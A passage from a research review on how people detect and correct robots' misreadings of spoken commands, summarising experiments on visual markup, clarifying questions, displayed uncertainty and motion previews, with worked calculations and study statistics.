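| Errors, no help | 17 | 19% | 29% | 7.6 | 140 |
| Errors, spoken description | 11 | 12% | 19% | 7.3 | 201 |
| Errors, markup | 11 | 9% | 16% | 6.7 | 149 |
| Errors, questions | 11 | 10% | 16% | 6.2 | 150 |

Fifty-five people took part, five of them twice. All three kinds of help significantly reduced reference problems. Markup and questions also significantly reduced the share of scenes that people gave up on, while the drop with descriptions could have been due to chance. None significantly reduced the time people took. The groups took part at different times, so some of the differences may reflect who was in each group.

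Descriptions seem to have been the slowest form of help, although the difference in time was not significant. Schütte suggests that people may have spent longer listening, or may have struggled to match the spoken description to the picture. The second explanation seems more likely, because scenes took 61 seconds longer than in the group without help, and the robot's extra speech accounted for only about 7 of those seconds. It also agrees with the maze experiments, where only the drawn path helped.

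A "reference problem" is a command for which the robot found no matching object, or more than one, and said so with a message such as "Sorry, I can't find any red balls that fit your description." This is non-understanding; a misreading produces no such message. If the robot sees a red box as green, it may respond to "Pick up the green box" by lifting the red one without reporting a problem. Schuette, Kelleher and Mac Namee (2014) state in *The Effect of Sensor Errors in Situated Human-Computer Dialogue*, an early report on the project, that they did not count commands the robot had matched to the wrong object.

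The thesis offers only weak evidence of such cases. People used an undo button to reverse 1.8% of actions when they had errors and no help, compared with 0.9% to 1.7% when they had help, but the differences were not significant. The undo rate also does not measure the hit rate, because people used the button after their own mistakes too and could reverse an action by typing "Put it down" instead.

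After the robot reported a reference problem, people's next action was to ask for information 32% to 37% of the time, depending on the kind of help. After the robot accepted a command, they did so only 2% to 4% of the time. Most accepted commands were presumably correct, so there was often nothing to ask about, but the robot could also have misread a command it accepted, and people rarely checked. A display that appears only on request will therefore mostly appear after the robot has already reported a problem.

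People made more use of the check that took less effort in advance. They turned on the markup at the start of a scene 33% of the time, compared with 14% for the spoken description. The markup took one click and a glance, while the description meant listening to several sentences.

### How people repaired the dialogue

Schütte traced what happened after a planted error made the robot fail to find an object. People eventually got the robot to pick up the intended object in 64% of these episodes without help, 81% with descriptions, 74% with questions and 69% with markup. The markup figure is low partly because 9 of the 58 episodes ended when the software accepted an arrangement that did not match the target. Successful repairs took 4.5 commands on average without help, 3.1 with descriptions and 2.6 with markup.

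If typing "the red ball near the yellow ball" failed, a person could choose another landmark or replace the landmark with the ball's position ("the red ball in the back"). They could also replace an unreliable colour with a position, since the planted errors did not affect how the robot located objects.

People who had seen the robot's view often took a different route and adopted its mistake. If the robot saw the yellow ball as a yellow box, they asked for the red ball "near the yellow box". In repairs without any information request, 11% consisted only of changing an object's stated colour or its stated shape. The share rose to 36% after a description and 45% after markup. (These figures cover the object being picked up. Changes to a landmark, as in the yellow-box example, come on top.)

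This gets the task done but doesn't correct the robot's error. The next person to mention the yellow ball will have the same problem, and someone who asks for a yellow box may get the ball. A display in a working system should probably let the operator correct a wrong label as well as read it.

Showing what the robot can see may also prevent some bad commands. In *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality* (2025), 41 people asked a robot to hand over objects and had to judge which ones were within its field of view. They judged correctly for 66% of requests when the field of view was not shown, and for 71% to 95% when it was drawn in one of four ways. Blocks drawn at the task area gave the best result. The study measured how well people choose commands the robot can carry out. Better choices would reduce misreadings caused by objects the robot can't see, but the study does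 not show whether people catch the misreadings that remain.

### Noticing an error and telling the robot

An operator who notices a misreading still has to object to it, and *Human-in-the-loop error detection in an object organization task* (2024) suggests that this step can often fail. Thirty-one visitors to a technology museum in Vienna arranged six objects on a shelf. A Pepper robot reported where it thought each object was, by speech, on its tablet or both, and asked whether the report was correct. The visitors were giving a demonstration rather than a command, but the check is the same as with an interpretation display. The errors were real failures of the robot's vision and occurred in 58 of 122 scans.

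After each of the 93 interactions, people wrote down any errors they had noticed on a questionnaire. By the team's count, they judged correctly in 90% of cases. They correctly identified the errors in 31 interactions, but in 7 of these they had told the robot that its report was correct. In another four, they mentioned an error neither to the robot nor on the questionnaire. Based on the cases the paper describes, when there was an error, people reported it on the questionnaire roughly 90% of the time but told the robot about it only about 70% of the time.

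In some of the four apparent misses, the person had noticed the error. Video showed one person telling the researcher that objects were missing, another remarking on a marker that was not there, and a third who stopped nodding when the robot mentioned a pair of pliers. They may have let the error go because the robot could not move the objects, so nothing depended on their answer, and because a "no" led to another scan. An operator whose robot is about to lift something has more reason to speak up. However, the visitors were also unusually alert to errors. Many tested the robot by hiding or overlapping objects, and did so more as the session went on.

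The paper does not give a clear false-alarm rate because in 12 interactions, people reported an error when the object positions were right but the robot had made other errors, such as mishearing the person.

People's judgement was wrong or incomplete in 9 interactions, 5 with speech alone, 2 with the tablet alone and 2 with both. These numbers are too small to rank the three, but speech may make omissions harder to notice. If the robot describes three of the six objects correctly and leaves out the rest, a person may well answer that it is correct, because everything it said is true. The gaps stay visible on a tablet. Twenty-three of the 31 participants preferred speech and the tablet together.

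*Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (2025) gives little reason to rely on a robot to detect an unspoken objection from a person's face. The researchers planted four types of conversational failure in 240 dialogues and asked people after each turn whether they had perceived an error. Computer-vision models barely did better than chance at detecting the failures. The study tested the models, not the people, so it can't be used to estimate how many misreadings operators catch.

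People can also misjudge the robot's movement when they have no display to check it against. In *VoicePilot* (2024), participants gave spoken commands to an assistive feeding robot, and a language model turned the commands into code. Some participants believed the robot had changed its behaviour as asked when it had run the wrong code. Others saw no change after the right code had run. Both mistakes happened especially with commands about speed and scoop size, where people have to judge a difference in degree. A display reading "speed: slow" would at least make the wrong setting visible.

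Displays also create problems. *Public speech recognition transcripts as a configuring parameter* (2025) examined conversations with a robot that showed people a transcript of what it had heard. People repeated or explained themselves in response to the text, but the robot could not tell that they were reacting to the transcript and not to something it had said. If an operator sees "cap" on the screen and says "no, cup", the robot needs to be able to link the correction to the displayed word.

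### Recent experiments with planted misreadings

Few experiments from 2024 to 2026 have deliberately made a robot misread commands and reported how many of the errors people caught. *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) comes close, varying whether a robot understood the participant correctly and whether the robot confirmed its understanding explicitly or only implicitly. In interviews, some people whose robot had misunderstood them said they reached mutual understanding only in the second round, after making more specific requests, and others said they never reached it. One participant whose robot had understood correctly felt understood whether or not the robot said so. These interviews describe the experience of being misread, but they cannot be used to calculate a hit rate or a false-alarm rate.

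*Mirror Eyes* (2025) has the more suitable design. Participants ask a robot aloud to put an object on a plate, and say "stop" if they notice it doing something else. In some trials the robot takes the wrong object, which people can notice early. In others it takes the right object to the wrong plate, which they can notice only later. The remaining trials contain no error, so researchers can also count false alarms. Each person does three trials with each of two versions of the robot's head, to test whether people pick up the information in its eyes without training. With so few trials per person, calculating a usable d′ requires pooling data from many participants.

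## Experiments in which the robot asks, or shows that it is unsure

A robot could ask a question only when it estimates that it is likely to be wrong, or move in a way that shows that it is unsure, instead of displaying its reading of every command. Several teams have built robots like this. Most measured how often the robot ended up with the right object, which reflects both the robot's own understanding and the operator's corrections.

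### When a question is worth its cost

Whitney, Rosen and colleagues (2017), in *Reducing Errors in Object-Fetching Interactions through Social Feedback*, model a request for an object as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model for choosing actions when an important fact is hidden. In their model, FETCH-POMDP, the hidden fact is which object the person wants. The robot keeps a belief, meaning a probability for every object on the table, and updates it whenever the person speaks, points or answers a question. It then chooses between picking an object (which ends the exchange), pointing at one and asking "this one?", and waiting for the person to say more.

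| Action | Reward |
|---|---|
| Pick the right object | +10 |
| Pick a wrong object | −12.5 |
| Point and ask | −6 |
| Wait | −1 |

The team first set the costs to the number of seconds each action takes, then tuned them in simulations and a small pilot study.

To update the belief, the robot multiplies the old probability of each object i by how well the new evidence fits it, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

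new belief in i ∝ old belief in i × p(words | i) × p(answer | i) × p(gesture | i)

For a single descriptive word w, the fit is

p(w | i) = (m + 0.2) / (nᵢ + 0.2N)

where m is 1 if w belongs to the object's own vocabulary and 0 if it doesn't, nᵢ is the size of that vocabulary, and N is the number of words the robot knows. The 0.2 keeps one misheard word from ruling out the right object.

Suppose the table holds two markers, two bowls and two spoons. Each kind of object has four words of its own, and the robot knows 12 words in all. The person says "marker". The probability of that word is 1.2 / 6.4 = 0.1875 if the person means a marker and 0.2 / 6.4 = 0.03125 if they mean anything else, a ratio of 6 to 1. The six objects started out equally likely, so the robot's belief is now 6/16 = 0.375 for each marker and 1/16 = 0.0625 for each other object.

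The robot then points at the left marker and asks "this one?", and the person says "no". The model assumes that people answer correctly 99% of the time.

| Object | Belief before the answer | Probability of "no" | Belief after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left marker | 0.375 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| Right marker | 0.375 | 0.99 | 0.596 |
| Each bowl or spoon | 0.0625 | 0.99 | 0.099 |

A fuller answer, such as "no, the other marker", helps more. It raises the right marker to 0.90, because the model treats "other" as a second "no" and "marker" as another matching word.

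The same numbers determine whether the question was worth asking. Picking an object that has probability p earns 10p − 12.5(1 − p) = 22.5p − 12.5 on average. Before the question, the best object had a probability of 0.375, so picking it would have earned −4.1. Asking about the left marker and then picking the likeliest object earns −1.8 on average, even after the cost of 6. (The real robot also considers waiting, and it estimates the value of each action by simulating a sample of possible replies.)

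The rule is easiest to see with only two candidates. One answer then lets the robot pick correctly 99% of the time, so asking beats picking when

22.5 × 0.99 − 12.5 − 6 > 22.5p − 12.5, which gives p < 0.99 − 6/22.5 ≈ 0.72

A robot that gives the left marker a probability of 0.75 therefore picks it without asking, although by its own estimate it will be wrong a quarter of the time. The threshold for asking depends on the penalty for an error. If the penalty for picking the wrong object were 100 instead of 12.5, the robot would ask whenever the probability of its best candidate was below about 0.94.

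### Selective asking compared with always and never asking

Whitney and colleagues tested the model on a two-armed Baxter robot with 16 people, who requested objects by speaking and pointing. The objects were two identical bowls, two identical markers and two identical spoons. Each person made 18 requests to a robot that never asked questions, 18 to one that used the decision model, and 18 to one that always asked at least one question and kept asking until it was 95% confident.

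Half of the people stood 3.2 metres from the objects, with look-alikes placed next to each other, 15 cm apart. From there, neighbouring objects differ in direction by only about 0.05 radians, while the model assumes a typical pointing error of 0.15 radians. Pointing straight at one marker therefore makes it only about 5% more likely than the look-alike beside it. The other half stood 1.22 metres from objects 45 cm apart, where the same calculation makes the intended object about 16 times as likely as its neighbour.

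In the crowded layout, selective asking was 11.1% more accurate than never asking and 1.05 seconds faster than always asking. It took 0.59 seconds longer than never asking, a difference that could be due to chance. In the spread-out layout, all three policies exceeded 97% accuracy, so asking could improve accuracy only slightly. Selective asking was 3.28 seconds faster than always asking in that layout.

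The paper probably overstates how certain these differences are. With eight people per layout, its statistical test cannot give a p-value below about 0.008 if each person counts as one data point. The paper reports values as small as 10⁻²², so the team must have counted each request separately, which treats 18 requests from one person as if they came from 18 people.

Whitney and colleagues had expected the robot that always asked to be the most accurate in the crowded layout. It was slightly less accurate than the robot that asked selectively, though again the difference could be chance. They explain that every question brings another spoken answer, which the speech recogniser can get wrong. It repeatedly transcribed "yes" as "hand". The model would treat "hand" as a descriptive word that fits no object, so the person's confirmation would have had no effect. Recognisers have improved since,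 but a noisy room can still make a long exchange less reliable than a short one.

After the experiment, six of the 16 people (38%) wrongly believed that the robot understood phrases such as "to the left of". The model ignores word order, so "the spoon to the left of the bowl" fits the bowls and the spoons equally well. The robot could still find the right spoon by asking, which corrected the error but hid its cause. People with this belief may go on using such phrases, and may be less watchful when the robot doesn't ask.

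The study provides little evidence about how well people catch misreadings. The robot's question "This one?" is a kind of read-back, and a person who answers "no" to the wrong marker has caught a misreading, but the paper does not report how people answered. Each trial ended when the robot announced its choice, so nobody could object to a wrong choice.

### Pointing at an object or highlighting it

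Moving an arm to point at a marker takes time, and an onlooker may misjudge where it is pointing. In *Mixed Reality as a Bidirectional Communication Interface for Human-Robot Interaction*, Rosen, Whitney and colleagues (2020) extended the decision model with two other ways to ask about an object. The robot could turn its face towards the object, or highlight it with a sphere drawn in the person's headset. In the model, looking carries a smaller penalty than pointing but is harder to interpret, so the robot looks only when the object stands well apart from the others. Highlighting carries the smallest penalty, and in the model people always understand it.

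Eighty people each made 18 requests by speech, pointing and gaze. The objects were three identical markers, two identical glasses and a rubber duck. For one group the robot never asked questions, for another it asked by pointing and looking, and for the third it asked with the highlight. Everyone wore the headset because it tracked their gaze, so discomfort from wearing it did not differ between the groups.

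| Robot's questions | People | Accuracy | Seconds per request | Trust (0–7) | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | .72 | 7.6 | 4.45 | 29.9 |
| Pointing and looking | 26 | .82 | 8.1 | 4.90 | 24.1 |
| Headset highlight | 27 | .93 | 5.1 | 5.40 | 19.0 |

The highlight was significantly more accurate and faster than pointing and looking. Workload was significantly lower in the two groups with questions than in the group without, presumably because answering a question takes less effort than repeating a request to a robot that gives no sign of what is wrong. Workload was also lower with highlighting than with pointing, but that difference could be due to chance (p = .18).

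The team also counted a trial as wrong if the robot had not picked anything after 30 seconds. A robot that cannot ask has to wait until the person happens to say something useful, so some of its errors may have been timeouts rather than wrong picks. The gain in accuracy from .72 to .93 is therefore an upper limit on how many misreadings the questions prevented.

Differences between the studies may explain why the headset did well here but had more errors than projection or a monitor in the earlier comparison by Sibirtseva and colleagues. Projectors and monitors, like the headset, mark the object directly, without waiting for an arm to move. Sibirtseva and colleagues deliberately left out a robot that points, while Rosen and colleagues left out projection because a projector cannot track gaze. The tasks also differed. In the earlier study, participants picked up blocks themselves, and the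 team suspected that the headset's narrow view hid part of the table. In the later one, participants had to answer yes or no while standing two metres from a row of objects about 1.2 metres long, which takes up only about 33 degrees of their view. The later study also used a newer headset model.

Together, the two studies suggest that marking the object is better than gesturing at it. They give no reason to prefer a headset where a projector would work.

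### Wording the question

A spoken question can help the person see what information the robot lacks. *Interactive Visual Grounding of Referring Expressions for Human-Robot Interaction* (Shridhar and Hsu, 2018) presents INGRESS, a system that generates a description of each object in view and compares it with the command. If several objects fit, the robot points at one and asks about it, as in "do you mean this blue plastic bottle?" If the description is too similar to those of the other candidates, the robot describes the object by its position instead. This avoids the problem of a read-back that merely repeats "the cup" when there are two cups on the table.

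In the experiment, 16 people each worked through 10 scenes. The experimenter gave the robot an ambiguous command such as "pick up the cup", and the robot asked about one candidate. The experimenter then had the participant choose a different object and correct the robot. Eight people used INGRESS and could reply with a correction such as "no, the red cup". The other eight used a robot that pointed and asked "do you mean this object?", and they could answer only yes or no.

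All 160 trials ended with the right object. INGRESS asked 1.16 questions on average and the simpler robot asked 1.91. People rated INGRESS much higher on how well it communicated what information it needed (4.4 against 1.6 out of 5). However, the two groups heard different questions and could also give different answers. Someone who can only say "no" has to wait for the robot to reach the right cup, however good its questions are.

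This design comes close to planting misreadings, because in every trial the robot's first question was about the wrong object. But participants had just chosen a different object, so they knew the robot was wrong. The study therefore measures how quickly people can correct a misreading they have already noticed.

About 79% of the corrections copied the form of the robot's question. When the robot asked about "this apple on the bottom right", people answered "the apple on the top left", and a few said they would not otherwise have described it that way. People can therefore learn from a well-worded question to give commands the robot can handle, much as the numbered labels on the PR2's screen led people to say "object 72".

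Newer systems can ask about a property instead of going through the objects one at a time. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain*, choose the property that is expected to remove the most uncertainty:

IG(a) = H(C) − Σᵥ p(v) H(C | a = v)

H(C) is the uncertainty about which candidate the person wants, and v runs over the values of property a, such as red or white. With four equally likely books, H(C) is 2 bits. If two are red, one orange and one white, asking about colour leaves 1 bit of uncertainty half of the time and none otherwise, so it reduces the uncertainty by 1.5 bits on average. If every book has a different title, asking about the title removes all 2 bits. When two properties tie, the system asks about the one that people find easier to remember. The team ranked the properties by surveying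 1,200 people, who put text and colour near the top for most kinds of object, and size and material near the bottom.

Crowdworkers then answered questions about photographs of 120 scenes. With this method, a vision-language model identified the intended object from the answer in 88.5% of cases, compared with 79.4% when the model had worded the question freely and 73.7% when it had chosen a single property by itself. A short question about a poorly chosen property therefore did worse than a long, rambling one. The test covered only the first question and excluded objects that the vision model had failed to detect.

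That exclusion matters for misreadings. One of the generated questions was "Which book would you like: the red, orange or white one?" Someone who wants a green book can tell from this list that the robot has missed it, but could not tell from "Which color book would you like?" The experiment could not test this benefit, because every book that people wanted was among the candidates.

### Naming what is unclear

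A command can also leave out how the robot should do something, such as keeping a full cup away from a laptop. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, studied this gap in robots that learn from demonstrations. A person guides the arm through a task several times, and the robot infers which features of the movement matter. If the cup stays upright every time, the person probably cares about its angle. If its distance from the laptop varies widely, the person either doesn't care about it or was attending to something else. The robot compares the variation in each feature with what simulations predict for features that people control and features they ignore. It then names the likely gap, for example "I am uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for another demonstration.

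Twelve people taught a real robot arm to carry a mug. Before demonstrating, they were given no guidance, shown the robot's current behaviour, or told in one sentence which feature the robot was unsure about. The team added the new demonstrations to a fixed earlier set and measured how much the robot's learned goals improved, on a scale normalised by the best and worst possible movements. The score rose by an average of 0.021 when people were told the feature, but fell by 0.018 when they had no guidance and by 0.016 when they had watched the robot.

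These are small changes, and much of the gain came from the learning program. Once the robot has named the laptop, the program can treat the next demonstration as being about the laptop and give it more weight for that feature. Without that weighting, the demonstrations that followed a named feature also made the score worse (−0.017). When the team applied the weighting to all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant.

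People overwhelmingly reported emphasising the right feature after hearing it named, but they often reported focusing on the wrong one after watching the robot move. They therefore often could not tell from a flawed movement what the robot had misunderstood, even though the experimenters had listed all four goals of the task in advance.

Naming the feature did not reliably reduce workload (25.6, against 28.1 with no guidance and 28.3 after watching the demonstration run), and equal numbers of people preferred the sentence and the demonstration run. The sentence was also ambiguous. Some people took "distance to the laptop" as a request to show a safe working distance and brought the mug closer than before, while others kept it as far away as they could. Merker and colleagues suggest adding a picture of the intended behaviour. They had the robot name the correct feature every time, so the study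 does not show what happens when a robot is unsure about one thing and wrong about another.

### Doubt shown through movement

A robot can show doubt without speaking. Hough and Schlangen (2017), in *It's Not What You Do, It's How You Do It*, used an arm that lifts puzzle pieces with a magnet. When someone names a piece, the robot's confidence is the gap between the probabilities of its best and second-best candidates. The arm can start to move once this gap reaches 0.05, so it may act on a very thin lead and change course as it hears more words. In one version, it moves more slowly when confidence is low, and pauses over the piece before picking it up:

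pause = 3 seconds × (1 − confidence)

If the best candidate has a probability of 0.5 and the next one 0.3, the confidence is 0.2 and the pause is 2.4 seconds. With probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, the pause is 0.3 seconds. A second version always moved at full speed and paused for 1.5 seconds.

The person can object while the arm is moving. In one example, the recogniser transcribes "green" as "grey", the arm moves toward the wrong piece, and the person says "uh, no". The robot treats this as an objection to its choice only if half of the expected movement time has passed, on the assumption that people cannot tell where the arm is going before then.

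Twelve students watched videos of both versions and rated, after each piece, how confident the robot seemed. One did not follow the instructions, which left 11. Their ratings correlated with the robot's internal confidence at .726 when its speed and pauses varied, and at .398 when they did not. People could apparently read degrees of doubt from the movement, at least when their only task was to watch and judge confidence.

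Hough and Schlangen note that conclusions from videos apply only tentatively to live interaction. Participants could not stop the arm, so the study has no hit rate. The design still gives operators more time to react when the robot estimates that an error is more likely, whether or not they read the signal correctly.

Hesitation can mean several things, though. *Dance2Hesitate* (2026), a dataset of hesitant robot movements, points out that people also use hesitation to negotiate who goes first, so an operator might take a pause over the cup as politeness. *Anatomy of Uncertainty* (2026) reviews earlier research in which observers associated hesitant movement with lower competence and a lower chance of success, which might at least make them watch more closely. It also finds that most methods reduce doubt to a yes-or-no signal, a single probability or one gesture. An operator who sees only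 a pause cannot tell whether the robot is unsure about the cup or the shelf.

### When the robot is confidently wrong

All of these designs depend on the robot's estimate of its own doubt. Methods such as KnowNo use calibration to decide when the robot should ask, but recent models often seldom ask at all. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) gave vision-language models 6,069 instructions that a robot should not simply carry out, such as a request to move "the wooden block" when there are several. The best model held back on 39.0% of them. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, which Google designed for planning robot actions, held back on 16.5%. *CLARA* (2026), which describes a system that makes such models ask about vague commands, similarly reports that they tend to overestimate their own understanding when they have no specific guidance.

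Better prompts raised the figure for Gemini Robotics to 93.6%, so the models can hold back when told how. But every instruction in this set calls for holding back, so the figure does not show how often the prompted model would question a clear command.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), by Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, comes closest to measuring what happens when a machine gives no sign of doubt, though it uses a puzzle instead of a robot. A person who sees the target pattern describes pieces to an AI model, which has to choose among 24 similar ones. Three OpenAI models asked for clarification on only 3.5% to 16.7% of turns. When the team separately asked the models how uncertain they were, the uncertainty they reported rose as the instructions became vaguer. It barely changed when there were look-alike pieces, even though these raised the error rate from 19%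 to 50%. Look-alike objects are also a common reason for a robot to pick the wrong one.

The team then showed 210 people recorded exchanges and asked how they would respond to each placement. People who saw only the model's usual message accepted 78% of wrong placements and could not tell them from correct ones. Others saw a precise description of the chosen piece, plus an expression of doubt on placements the experimenters knew were wrong. They accepted 36% of wrong placements and 74% of correct ones. If a rejected placement counts as a "stop", their hit rate was 64% and their false-alarm rate was 26%, which gives a d′ of about 1.0.

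A robot has no experimenter to tell it when it is wrong, so it has to use its own uncertainty to decide when to express doubt. Poelitz and colleagues tested this approach with a model whose uncertainty picked out errors only slightly better than chance. People deferred to the expressions of doubt but did not make better decisions. The team concludes that doubt expressed in the wrong places can do more harm than good.

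Vision-language-action models can show even less sign of doubt, and they tend to start moving when given an empty command. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), experimenters removed a bottle of salad dressing that a simulated arm had learned to pick up. The arm still reached for the bottle's usual place and closed its gripper on air.

A better rule for deciding when to ask does not help if the confidence it relies on is wrong. In the puzzle study, one model gave its own actions an average probability of 0.97, but only 53% of its placements were correct. At a confidence of 0.97, a robot using the two-candidate rule from the FETCH-POMDP would pick without asking, since the threshold is 0.72. Hough and Schlangen's arm would pause for less than a fifth of a second. The operator would get no question and see no hesitation, although nearly half of the placements were wrong.

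## Experiments in which people see the planned motion before the robot moves

If a robot plans its whole path in advance, an interface can display that path before the arm moves. This motion preview doesn't depend on the robot's estimate of its own uncertainty, so it can expose errors even when the robot is confident and wouldn't ask for help.

### How a preview works

A motion planner produces a set of joint angles for each moment of the movement. A graphics program sets the joints of a 3D model of the robot to these angles and draws the result. On a monitor, the drawn arm appears in a model of the scene, often built from depth-camera data. A headset draws the arm over the real table, so it needs the robot's exact position, which it can get from a printed marker on the robot's body. A projector casts flat shapes on the table or floor, which can show where the arm is going but not how high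 it will pass.

Designers also choose how much of the movement to draw. Rosen, Whitney and colleagues (2017), in *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays*, drew a series of arm poses at once, shaded from light to dark blue in time order. Macciò, Carfì and Mastrogiovanni (2022), in *Mixed Reality as Communication Medium for Human-Robot Collaboration*, animated a hologram of the arm that moves three seconds ahead of the real one. The system in *Evaluating the Impact of Adaptive Extended Reality on Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) shows a see-through robot at the final pose only, then removes it to avoid clutter. A final pose can hide a wrong object unless the display also draws that object, because the gripper appears at the shelf whether the robot has taken the red cup or the blue one.

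As with a read-back, approval is useful only if the robot then follows the preview. *Auriga Technical Report* (2026) describes control software that enforces this. It plans the whole sequence first, runs nothing if any part of the plan fails, and replays the accepted path without replanning. In this system, the AI model that controls the robot reviews the preview, and the simulation pauses during the review. On a real table, someone might move an object while the operator is still studying the preview, which could make the planned path out of date.

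A plain VLA outputs only a short stretch of movement at a time, so there is no complete path to draw. Its preview has to predict what the arm will do, for example as a video.

### What a drawn path can expose

Suppose again that the command is "put the red cup on the shelf".

| Misreading | What the preview shows |
|---|---|
| Wrong object | The gripper closes on the blue cup |
| Wrong place | The arm stops at the lower shelf |
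| Wrong action | The arm pushes the cup along the table |
| Unstated assumption (the cup should stand upright) | The cup lies on its side, if the preview draws the cup |
| Dropped condition ("once it's dry") | Nothing, because the path is the same for a wet cup |
| Wrong purpose (the robot is clearing the shelf's contents for disposal, and the operator wants to store the cup) | Nothing, unless the preview includes the later steps |

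The preview can expose errors about where the arm goes and what it touches, but not errors about why the robot is moving the cup or about a condition that changes only the timing. If the operator says "stop pouring when the glass is half full", the first seconds of the preview look the same whether or not the robot registered the word "half".

Even a wrong choice of object can be hard to notice when objects stand close together. If two markers are 5 cm apart and the headset draws the gripper 3 cm out of place, the gripper can appear closer to the marker the robot didn't choose. An outline around the chosen marker would help if the headset draws it in the right place.

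### Judging whether an arm will hit something

In the best-known experiment on previews, Rosen and colleagues asked 32 people to judge whether a Baxter robot's arm would hit blocks on a table, not whether the robot had misread a command. The team arranged the blocks so that some hid others from any one viewpoint. Each person judged the same 14 motions three times, in random order.

In one condition, participants watched the real arm move and pressed a stop button if they thought it was about to hit something. In the other two, the arm stayed still, and participants judged whether it would hit something by looking at a drawing of its planned path on a monitor or in a HoloLens headset. They could turn the view on the monitor with a mouse and keyboard, or walk around the table with the headset on.

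| | Headset | Monitor | Watching the real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | .76 | .66 | .60 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.79 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Seconds per judgement | 11.95 | 19.39 | Not comparable |
| Workload (0–100) | 35.4 | 42.3 | 37.1 |
| "I could accurately predict collisions" (1–7) | 5.28 | 3.38 | 4.06 |

People were significantly more accurate with the headset than with the monitor or when watching the arm. The monitor was not significantly better than watching the arm on accuracy (p = .065) or d′ (p = .42), even though watchers had to decide while the arm was moving. Workload was significantly lower with the headset than with the monitor, but not significantly lower than with watching. The paper reports that the headset cut the time per judgement by 62%, but this looks like a mistake. The time fell from 19.39 to 11.95 seconds, which is 62% of the original time and therefore a 38% reduction.

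Much of the headset's advantage may come from how people changed their viewpoint. Many called the mouse controls cumbersome or confusing, and about a third said they liked being able to walk around the robot. A monitor with easier controls might have done better.

Everyone completed the watching condition first, so they had already practiced by the time they used the two displays. They may also have remembered some of the motions, since each condition used the same 14. Even with these advantages, the monitor was not clearly better than a stop button. The comparison between headset and monitor is more reliable because the team alternated their order.

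About a quarter of judgements were wrong even with the headset. Its display covered only a small part of the wearer's view, and some participants noticed that the drawn arm did not line up with the real one. The headset also could not hide the drawn arm behind real blocks, which removed an important depth cue for judging whether the arm would pass in front of a block or through it.

Checking for a misreading is easier than foreseeing a collision, because the operator already knows which cup they meant. The error rate of one in four is therefore probably too high for misread commands when the objects are well separated. The experiment didn't test this, because participants gave no commands and every motion had the same start and end points, whereas many misreadings would appear in a preview as a wrong destination.

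The headset's advantage in showing depth should also help at crowded tables, where the operator has to see which of several objects the gripper will reach. The headset may also add time there. In the earlier invented example, a 3-second check saved time when the robot misread more than 3.3% of commands. If each check took 12 seconds, the threshold would be about 13%. A glance at the end of a path should take much less than 12 seconds, but this experiment didn't test that.

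Some robot teams also use previews in practice to check for collisions. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) recommends that operators inspect a transparent copy of the robot for collisions and faulty poses before running a motion. It gives the example of a robot climbing out of a car in the DARPA Robotics Challenge, where a fall would have lost the competition.

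### Seeing the wrong target and waiting

*Mirror Eyes*, the experiment in which a robot deliberately misreads spoken requests, tests a much simpler preview. The robot looks at the object it will take, and later at the plate it will use, before its arm gets there. In one version, its screen-based eyes also show a mirror image of what it is looking at.

People said "stop" slightly earlier with the mirror images than with plain eyes, after 9.47 seconds on average compared with 10.32. The averages were 4.66 and 5.52 seconds for a wrong object, and 14.58 and 15.76 seconds for a wrong plate. These gains are small given that the robot looked at the wrong plate well before its arm moved there. A few people used that time and stopped the robot about ten seconds earlier than people usually did with plain eyes.

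Most of the others seemed to notice the robot looking at the wrong plate, but waited for the arm to confirm it. The researchers suggest that the robot's gaze was ambiguous, since it might look at a plate while scanning the table. A drawing of the arm placing the bottle on that plate would be less ambiguous. A system that waits for the operator's approval before moving would also prevent the operator from putting off the decision until the arm moves.

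The paper reports neither a hit rate nor a false-alarm rate, but the hit rate can be estimated from its statistics. The analysis of stopping times has 124 residual degrees of freedom and four combinations of eyes and error type, which implies 128 recorded stops. The 33 participants saw 132 errors, so they apparently stopped about 97% of them. With so few misses, the mirror images could affect how quickly people caught misreadings but could hardly affect how many they caught. Operators in everyday use would probably miss more, because two-thirds of the trials contained an error and the participants had nothing to do but monitor the robot.

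### Vetoing a planned action

An operator who sees a wrong plan needs a way to change it. In *ARROCH* (Chandan, Kudalkar and colleagues, 2021), a person works on a jigsaw puzzle while three wheeled robots deliver objects to a storage room. The robots have no arms, so the person has to open the door for them. A tablet shows the robots and their planned routes as if the walls were transparent, and buttons let the person say, for example, that they can't open the door for the next four minutes.

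The software turns each choice into a logical constraint. To keep robots out of an area, it uses

`:- in(A,I), area(A), step(I).`

This rules out any plan in which a robot is in area A at step I. The planner then searches for new action sequences that satisfy all the constraints.

The method suits a person who agrees with the robots' goals but objects to their route or timing. It is less suited to correcting a misread command, because the feedback changes the constraints but not the goals. If a robot has misread "take this to the office" as "take this to the kitchen", forbidding one corridor makes it plan another route to the kitchen. Forbidding the kitchen would stop it but wouldn't make the office its goal. The person can also choose only from constraints a designer thought of in advance.

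Eleven students used both ARROCH and a standard on-screen robotics display, which showed the robots' positions and routes but took no feedback. The combined completion time of the person and robots was significantly shorter with ARROCH, and participants found it less distracting. The two systems differed in both the display and the feedback, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Chandan and colleagues tested feedback on its own only in simulation. Feedback shortened the work and reduced the number of times the simulated person had to open the door, as long as that person was reasonably willing to help. But they had programmed the simulated person to use the feedback button at the right moments, which a real person might not do.

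*GenComUI* (2025) is more relevant to misread commands. After a person describes a task aloud, the robot draws the route it has understood. Nineteen of 20 participants preferred this to the version without drawings. They said it helped them verify that the robot had understood, and one described seeing immediately whether an instruction had got through and then correcting it. Several also had trouble remembering what the robot had said earlier while it was still talking, whereas a drawing stays in view. These comments suggest that people use a drawn route to check the robot's understanding, but they don't show how often people would approve a wrong route.

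### Working beside the robot

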